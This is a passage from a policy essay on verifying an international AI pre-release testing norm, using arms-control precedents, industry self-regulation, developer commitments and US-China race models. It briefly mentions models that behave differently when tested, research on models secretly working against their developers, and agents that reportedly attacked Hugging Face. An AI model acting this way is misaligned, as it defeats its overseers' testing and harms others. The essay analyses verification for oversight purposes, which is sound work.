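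Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can move into it. Early satellites did a few recognisable jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could spot a Soviet one carrying bombs. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both countries' armed forces relied on satellites for much of their work. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would disclose too much.

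Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, but their forecast concerns limits on military AI. If a norm required tests of every model above a certain level of ability, inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would need to know if governments exempted their military models, as they probably would, because a developer could then avoid a test by calling its model military. The forecast also goes beyond the evidence, since the 24 technologies exclude those that only improve other weapons, and much of what AI does for armed forces is of that kind. Their worry about disclosure applies fully to testing, because the weights and methods that a tester might see are useful almost everywhere.

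### Nuclear, chemical and biological inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked since the 1970s that countries without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. It aims to detect any loss within a set time, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a bomb. The limit is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

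For its first two decades, the system covered little beyond what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium and had done some of its weapons work at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited regularly. Earlier inspectors had counted the declared material there, but the secret work was in other buildings. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, admit inspectors to more places at a day's notice or less, and let them swab for traces of undeclared work. They may still shield commercial secrets. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have brought it into force.

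Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries could accept inspections of their nuclear plants because the plants are largely separate from the rest of their armed forces and industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would learn much about the army. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

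Iraq's later history shows what can happen when that separation is missing. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the sites involved. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as proof of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without the trade-off, though one case cannot establish that. But a developer that keeps foreign testers away from its servers could likewise be protecting its weights rather than hiding a failed test.

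Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit private factories. The convention protects secrets mainly through "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The host must then make a reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns another way. American chemical companies helped design and test the procedures, and in 1997 they urged the Senate to ratify the convention. They had a commercial reason to do so, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. Vaynman and Volpe add that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

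Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The convention's verification procedures have been less useful against a member determined to cheat. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the convention's organisation later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

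The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992, a delay too long for any plausible value of d. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum openness needed to detect cheating exceeded the maximum a state could safely allow. The technology does not fully explain the outcome, though, because several American allies with large drug industries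 were ready to accept the text.

Training a frontier model is like making nuclear material in that it takes large amounts of scarce equipment, which outsiders can hope to find. The finished model is more like a germ culture, because it is small and anyone who has it can copy it. Most proposals for verification therefore begin with the chips used for training.

### What a testing norm needs verified

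To know that a developer has kept to a duty to test, outsiders need to confirm four claims:

1. The developer tested every model that the norm covers.
2. The model it tested is the one it deployed.
3. Its elicitation was adequate.
4. It reported the results honestly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could apply to these claims. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, "network taps" that record some of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The study is a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips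 for several months.

The layers that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that vetted its staff and limited how many people knew. As of mid-2025, the hardware layers still needed substantial research. Security features in chips could reveal the most, but researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken those of leading companies, and fixing a hardware flaw usually requires replacing the chip. Replacing four million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because governments could design them jointly and add them to existing machines, but the most powerful taps would require redesigned equipment next to the chips.

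No single layer has to be very good. If three layers each have a 15 per cent chance of catching a breach in a given round, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent. That exceeds the one in three needed when T was 9. But Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so strong checks on three claims help little if the fourth is poorly checked.

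### Was every model tested, and is it the one in use?

It is fairly easy to check that a developer has tested every model it releases publicly, because anyone can compare the products on sale with the list of test reports. Models that a company or government uses only internally are much harder to find. Inspectors would have to locate every large collection of chips and then account for what the chips were doing.

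*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none were removed. The paper proposes tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading training over many sites. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could compare the amount of computing a developer declares with the amount its chips could have done. Power readings might expose undeclared work, and re-running random parts of the declared work could show whether the declaration was true.

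Another method would let inspectors largely rule out some data centres as sites for large training runs. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but very slow links to the outside, so it can answer users' questions in text but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access and monitoring, but no access to code. However, none of these methods would reliably catch a developer that slightly retrained a tested model to remove its safeguards, because the retraining would be small enough to fall within the margin of error.

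To show that the tested model is the deployed one, a developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Outsiders would then need proof that the machines serving customers use weights with that fingerprint. Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign certificates recording which model produced which output, and report that a limited version already exists as open software. Inspectors could also re-run a random sample of answers, although a model does not always give exactly the same answer twice.

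Scher and Thiergart suggested running the model, in the test and in deployment, inside a protected part of the chip that accepts only programs both sides have approved. They expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Without such hardware, outsiders can put test questions to the public service and compare the answers with those in the report, but a dishonest developer might recognise the questions and send them to a different model. Governments would also have to decide which updates need a new test, since developers often change a model's instructions and filters without changing its weights.

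### Was the test thorough, and did the developer report it honestly?

Adequate elicitation is the hardest of the four claims to verify. A log can prove that testers allowed ten attempts and gave the model certain tools, but not that an eleventh attempt or a better tool would have made no difference. Baker and colleagues exclude the design of good tests from their study, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation may be too young to verify many important properties even if the security problems are solved. Models that behave differently when tested make verification harder still.

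The best available check is to let outsiders try to elicit the model's capabilities themselves. They could work as evaluators embedded in the company or on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that the verifying side supplies and operates while the developer controls what information leaves. The developer would more readily accept a fixed test, because it can inspect the test in advance and limit the output to a pass or a fail. But skilled testers need to see the model's answers and adjust their approach. Convincing elicitation therefore requires the kind of access most likely to reveal secrets.

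Honest reporting is easier to verify, because the same protected hardware that runs a test can also sign the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this sort in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The partners were willing, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the method would work against a developer that wanted to cheat.

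A signature also does not prevent a developer from running a test ten times and submitting only the mildest result. To prevent that, the chips would have to record every run, with no way for the developer to skip the recording or delete it. Baker and colleagues outline a way to do this, but it depends on chip security that does not yet exist. Until then, the best protection is probably that staff could report discarded results. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But far fewer people would know about a discarded test result, and that number may shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

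| Claim | Checks that could start soon | Checks that need development | Can outsiders check it without seeing weights or training secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every covered model tested | Lists of releases, chip counts, whistleblowers | Chip tracking, power sensors, network taps | Yes for public releases; for internal models, only with secure analysis of the developer's records |
| Same model deployed | Sample questions to the public service | Signed certificates, protected hardware | Yes, with a fingerprint of the weights |
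| Adequate elicitation | Outside testers, interviews with staff | Agreed standards for a thorough search | Only in part; testers may need safeguards removed and details of the training |
| Honest results | Repeat tests, whistleblowers | Complete records that nobody can delete | Yes, if secure hardware signs the results |

If the answer is yes, no foreign official has to read the secrets, but the developer would still have to trust the machine that processes them. The sensor at the missile plant involved the same trade-off, since it examined every missile and reported only whether that missile was banned.

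### Whether a norm can start with less

Downs and his colleagues argued that shallow agreements need little enforcement. Supporters of a gradual approach therefore reply that governments could adopt a shallow norm now and add checks as trust grows. Belfield sets out such a path for an international AI agency. Governments would first run evaluations and develop the Network, then agree on safeguards, then monitor compliance, and only at the end try out audits and inspections of data centres.

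The older regimes give this reply some support. The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s without inspectors. Nuclear inspectors began with declared material and later gained wider access. But governments granted that access because Iraq had deceived the inspectors, not because two decades of cooperation had built trust. After 29 years of an unverified ban on biological weapons, governments still had not agreed on visits to laboratories.

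In a later book on arms control, Vaynman explains the difference by arguing that when domestic upheaval makes an adversary harder to predict, states that had relied on informal understandings adopt lightly monitored agreements, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. If she is right, light monitoring suits governments that already trust each other a little, such as most members of the Network. A lightly monitored duty might not reassure either the United States or China.

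Work on verification need not delay a shallow norm. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would need much of the same equipment under any rules, because they must always establish which models, data and code a developer used. Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of research, so governments that wait for a treaty before funding it will have few methods ready for inspections. In the meantime, governments could require developers to test the models they release publicly, since outsiders can see those releases. This requirement would not cover models that developers keep for their own use, and a developer could postpone a test by delaying a model's release while using it internally.

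## The case for norms built by the developers themselves

Some people want the few companies at the frontier to set the testing norm, because a developer can already examine the models it keeps for internal use, while foreign inspectors may wait years for a way to do so. These companies also wrote many of the existing tests and know where those tests fail. They sell the same models in dozens of countries, so a practice one of them adopts can spread across borders without a treaty. They can also act quickly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and by 15 October some were working inside Anthropic. By comparison, the Network took twenty months to publish guidance on one family of tests.

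The companies also share the damage from one another's accidents, since a disaster at one could bring lawsuits, strict laws and lost customers to all. Suppose there are five developers, and an accident costs the developer that causes it 100 and each of the others 40. Thorough testing costs a developer 8 and makes it 5 percentage points less likely to cause an accident. A developer that tests saves itself 5 on average, which is less than it spends, but it also saves each of the other four 2. If all five test, each ends up 5 better off than if none did. A developer that skipped testing while the others tested would gain 3, but the other four would together lose 8, which gives them good reason to arrange a penalty larger than 3.

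American nuclear operators arranged such penalties. American chemical companies, which also suffered from each other's accidents, went without them for more than a decade.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that operators supported INPO because they recognised that any one of them could affect all the rest. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

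Liability law tied the operators together even more closely. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the operators founded INPO when they realised that they were in effect insuring each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

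INPO's inspection teams include staff from other operators and visit every American reactor about every two years. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that some 13,000 experts had taken part. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the chief executives must attend the meeting where the evaluations are discussed, and that those whose plants perform poorly must answer for it. If a plant does not improve, INPO can take the matter to the owner's board. According to slides published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives, and INPO's ratings affect insurance premiums. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

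Rees describes a case in which a nuclear plant's owner was able to ignore INPO until the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then took his criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

Nobody can say with much precision how far INPO improved reactor safety. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. Much of the praise for INPO comes from people who worked for it or belonged to it.

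The nuclear industry also offers the best precedent for a norm shared by companies in hostile countries. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members review each other's plants as INPO's do, though less often. The company that ran the Fukushima plant was a member, and WANO's *Peer review* says the association moved towards a review every four years, with a follow-up after two, only after the 2011 accident there.

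### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Investors had come to treat chemical accidents as a problem for the whole industry. Andrew King and his colleagues found that when one company had an accident, the share prices of companies in related businesses fell too, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. The American chemical industry's trade association responded to public distrust with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety whose national programme dates from 1989. Every member promised to follow the codes, but at first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association had no working system for punishing those that did not.

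King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership led companies to pollute less. Plant size and product type both affect how much a company pollutes, and Michael Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the study, which covered 1,500 chemical companies, allowed for both. Members cut their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

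Companies chose whether to belong, so part of the gap may reflect the kind of company that joined. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem of adverse selection in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from a respectable label, and if the label is easy to get, it will be among the first to apply. This explanation is hardly more encouraging for a voluntary norm, because outsiders could infer nothing good about a company from its membership.

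Responsible Care did work for shareholders. After it began, an accident at one company did much less harm to the share prices of the others. Suppose, in the five-developer example, that a reassuring code cuts the damage to each bystander from 40 to 10 without leading anyone to test more. When one developer skips a test, the other four now have a combined expected loss of 2 instead of 8, so they have less reason to police it. A code that calms the public without changing what companies do therefore weakens the shared interest that was supposed to make self-regulation work.

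According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, the chemical association later replaced the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification, and set up a system for disciplining members and helping those that fell short. King and his colleagues then found members more likely to have management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. This before-and-after contrast within one industry is better evidence for checks and penalties than the comparison with nuclear power, because the two industries differed in so many other ways.

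One of those differences, which matters a great deal for AI, is that American electric utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO. An engineer who inspected another company's plant learned little that could help their own company take its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could take home a developer's most valuable methods, so developers would almost certainly need independent inspectors instead of each other's staff. INPO's secrecy would also be a problem. Confidential grades may help operators be frank with each other, but a foreign government would have to see the results of an AI developer's tests to decide whether to trust them.

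### What AI developers have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more signed later. Most were American, but the first group also included companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China (Zhipu AI). They promised to assess the risks of their models before release and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. If they could not keep a model below that level, they would not develop or deploy it. Each also promised to publish a framework explaining this by the next summit, in February 2025.

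About a dozen companies had published a safety framework by early 2025. A typical framework names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the developer will add once its tests find that a model has one of these abilities. Each company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and may revise both. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so their commitments are no longer entirely voluntary.

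Anthropic has shown how easily a company can revise such a promise. Its first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed the unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if every developer adopted the same rule, none would pause in a close race. Critics objected, but nobody could make Anthropic keep its original commitment.

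The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the industry has to a common body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. It publishes useful reports on how to assess dangerous abilities and how to use outside assessors, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Unlike INPO, the Forum does not inspect or grade its members.

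In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, separately signed similar safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for serious risks by trying to make them misbehave, and to be more open about their safety work. The overlap with the Seoul text suggests that companies in both countries could accept similar language, but neither group can tell from it whether the other is keeping its commitments.

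Some American developers have also let governments test models before release. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institutes had limited time and no power to stop a release. Even so, the British institute obtained models from foreign companies that had no legal duty to provide them, which no treaty had achieved. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a broader scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that this too is voluntary.

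### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with continuing, employee-like access to a developer while it builds its models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes the case for such evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that a test of the finished model comes too late for some risks. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did so long before any release. Much also depends on things that no test of a model can measure, such as whether the company monitors all its internal uses.

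Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised to match Amodei's proposal and give evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have carried out the idea quite differently.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

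Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

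OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors:

- Apollo has six people there for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
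- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics replied that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, say that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The terms also prevent Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something,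 and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It had earlier fired three safety employees, who later said they feared it was retreating from the September promise. So far, OpenAI has received some bad publicity for falling short.

These arrangements are still the most serious checks that any developer has accepted. Outsiders find it hardest to verify that a developer tested thoroughly, and an evaluator who can see the training records and run experiments can judge this far better than one who receives a finished model for a week. Under an international norm, though, a government in Beijing or Delhi would have to trust a partly redacted report from an organisation that the developer chose, and the government's own experts would have no way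 to repeat the work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing passage that allows for these steps to become law later.

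More companies back the accord than back embedded evaluators, but the accord requires less of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. An auditor could satisfy the accord by checking that a company's controls work as the company intended. OpenAI presents its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord, but thinks they do not meet Altman's pledge, which is more specific.

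The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed in the accord to meet regularly to set standards. INPO needed several years to gain its authority, and these meetings could in time produce common grades or a shared auditor, although the accord doesn't require either.

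| Commitment | Who checks it | What a breach costs | Does it reach developers outside the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody with formal authority | Criticism | Yes, including a few in China |
| Company safety frameworks | The company; the EU's AI Office for those that signed Europe's safety chapter | Criticism, plus possible EU action where the law applies | Some |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | No published penalty | Its founders and first two recruits are American |
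| Chinese companies' commitments | No independent checker | No published penalty | Chinese companies only |
| Government access agreements | British and American testers, on models they receive | Loss of the government's goodwill | Mainly American developers so far, though foreign testers take part |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within agreed access | An unfavourable public report | No |
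| White House accord | Auditors that each company picks, and its board | No legal penalty | No |

Breaking a promise can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertised tests it had not run would risk legal action. But such a case would punish the false statement, so a developer that openly withdrew its promise, as Anthropic did, would face much less risk.

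### The antitrust limit

Developers could agree among themselves to penalise those that skip tests, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Competitors can usually develop a technical standard together, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. But an agreement to hold back products until they pass a test looks much more like an agreement to restrict supply. Developers that jointly cut off a rival for skipping tests could also face a complaint that they had organised a boycott.

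Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. An engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. There are reasons for such suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of using a joint agreement on pollution controls to delay their installation. The companies settled without admitting the accusation.

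The law therefore gives developers the most freedom to make the least demanding commitments. They can share test methods and probably run common tests with little legal risk, but a joint duty to delay a release needs much more care. A developer can announce its own policy and hope that rivals copy it, which is roughly how the embedded evaluators began. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement. Neither option lets them punish a developer that refuses to take part.

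Congress could permit developers to make a narrow agreement on testing, or it could require the tests by law so that they would not need an agreement. Either step would give developers something like the regulator that backed INPO. But an American exemption would not protect them from European or Chinese competition law, so an agreement that included DeepSeek or Mistral would need the consent of several governments.

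## The case that rivalry between the United States and China will defeat a norm

A testing agreement covering American and Chinese developers would need both governments' consent, and sceptics doubt that either would keep to it for long. They accept that both countries would be safer if both tested, but they think each government cares more about its position relative to the other and may expect the contest to end before anyone could punish it for cheating. Events in 2026 give the sceptics a good deal of support, although the American Treasury Secretary has said that the two countries expect to discuss pre-release testing.

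### Gains measured against a rival

Joseph Grieco set out the theory in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), a reply to Keohane and others who expected institutions to help states cooperate. Today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so a state wants to know who will gain more from a deal as well as whether it will gain at all. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V),

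where V is what the state gets, W is what its partner gets, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. He expected k to be larger when the partner is an old adversary, when the issue concerns security, and when the gains are easy to turn into power. All of this applies to the United States and China in frontier AI.

In the earlier example of a testing agreement that favours A's developers, joint testing is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, while mutual neglect is worth 1 to each. B would gain 1 by agreeing, but if it subtracts k times A's lead, the agreement is worth only 2 − 2k to it, and it refuses if k is above 0.5. Agreement on shared methods can withstand stronger rivalry. When both countries used A's preferred method, A got 3 and B got 2, and neither got anything if the methods differed, so B accepts A's method if k is below 2. A rivalry strong enough to defeat a duty to test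 could therefore leave room for common methods.

Even a perfectly balanced duty becomes harder to sustain. In the original dilemma, a party that cheats alone gets 5 while the other gets 0, and a party that minds the gap values this outcome at 5 + 5k. Cooperation then pays only when

d ≥ (2 + 5k) / (4 + 5k).

The threshold for d, the weight on the next round, is 0.5 when k is 0 and about 0.78 when k is 1.

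### A contest that one round might settle

The value of d also depends on whether a party expects a next round. Suppose both governments believe that each new generation of models has an even chance of settling the contest for good, whatever either of them does about testing. A party that would otherwise give the next round a weight of 0.9 now gives it 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5 even if the party doesn't mind a gap. With the usual payoffs, cooperation is worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8. The threat to stop cooperating later is a much weaker deterrent when there may not be another round.

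The two problems together can defeat cooperation that would survive either one alone. If each generation has a one-in-four chance of settling the contest and k is 0, d falls to 0.675, which is still high enough to support cooperation. If k is 1 but nobody expects a decisive lead, d stays at 0.9 and cooperation also survives. When both problems are present, d is 0.675, below the threshold of 0.78, so cooperation fails.

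American officials often talk as the sceptics would predict. President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If a country's safety depends on its lead, a test that delays a release harms national security as well as the developer's business.

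### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and the first to succeed wins outright. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

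A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which rearranges to

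s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't provoke the follower. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.8, that level is 0.25, which means a three-in-four chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.5.

A norm of full safety would benefit both teams. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.25, and the follower 0.2 instead of 0.05. But if the leader kept to the norm, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race, and get about 0.8. Nobody could punish it afterwards because the race would be over.

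Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners on safety. If a testing norm has the two countries' institutes exchange scores on unreleased models, the scores may reveal that the race is closer than either government thought. Exchanging test methods would reveal little about which country is ahead.

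### What the sceptics have to assume

The race model has one winner, one finish line and no benefit from safety except avoiding disaster. No release so far has ended the contest between American and Chinese developers, and a developer can lose customers over a dangerous product long before any finish line. The repeated game also makes the sceptics' assumptions clearer. In the version where d fell to 0.45, the contest was going to end soon whether or not anyone cheated. Cheating looks much less attractive if only a breach can end the contest.

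Suppose d is 0.9, k is 0, and a breach gives the cheat an even chance of winning the contest for good. If it does not win, both sides neglect testing from then on, which is worth 10 in total. Cooperating for ever is worth 30. If winning is worth W, a breach is worth

5 + 0.9(0.5W + 0.5 × 10) = 9.5 + 0.45W,

and W would have to be about 46 before cheating paid. So the sceptics need governments to believe either that the contest will end soon whatever they do, or that winning is worth about one and a half times as much as permanent cooperation. Some people in both capitals may believe one of these things, but neither is an established fact about AI.

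In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that concern about relative gains loses most of its effect when there are more than two states. If A and B make the lopsided agreement while three other countries stay outside it with 1 each, B gets 2 and the other four average 1.75. If B compares itself with that average, it is ahead and accepts the agreement whatever the value of k. But Snidal accepted that such concerns can block cooperation between two states that watch mainly each other. Washington and Beijing fit that description better than most pairs of governments.

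Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) assumes that states want only to do well themselves. They care about a rival's gains if the rival could later use them to attack. If an attacker would suffer little from fighting, a state that falls behind may lose everything, so it refuses a deal that helps the other side more. If an attacker would suffer greatly, the rival can't exploit its advantage, and the same deal becomes possible. Nuclear weapons make open war between the United States and China extremely destructive for both, which favours cooperation. Hacking is much less dangerous for the attacker, though, and a country with a better model for breaking into computer networks could use it without starting a war. On Powell's account, a testing duty should be hardest to agree on for hacking, the ability that governments already test most.

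Rivals have also agreed on much more sensitive matters. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic missiles in May 1972, less than three weeks after American forces had mined the North Vietnamese harbour of Haiphong, which Soviet ships used. The naval treaties, the 1987 missile treaty and the nuclear test ban were also between countries preparing to fight each other. In most of these cases, each side could check on the other without exposing much. Governments cannot yet do this with an unreleased AI model. Rivalry alone therefore does not rule out a norm, but the history of arms control gives little reason to expect one before verification improves.

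### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

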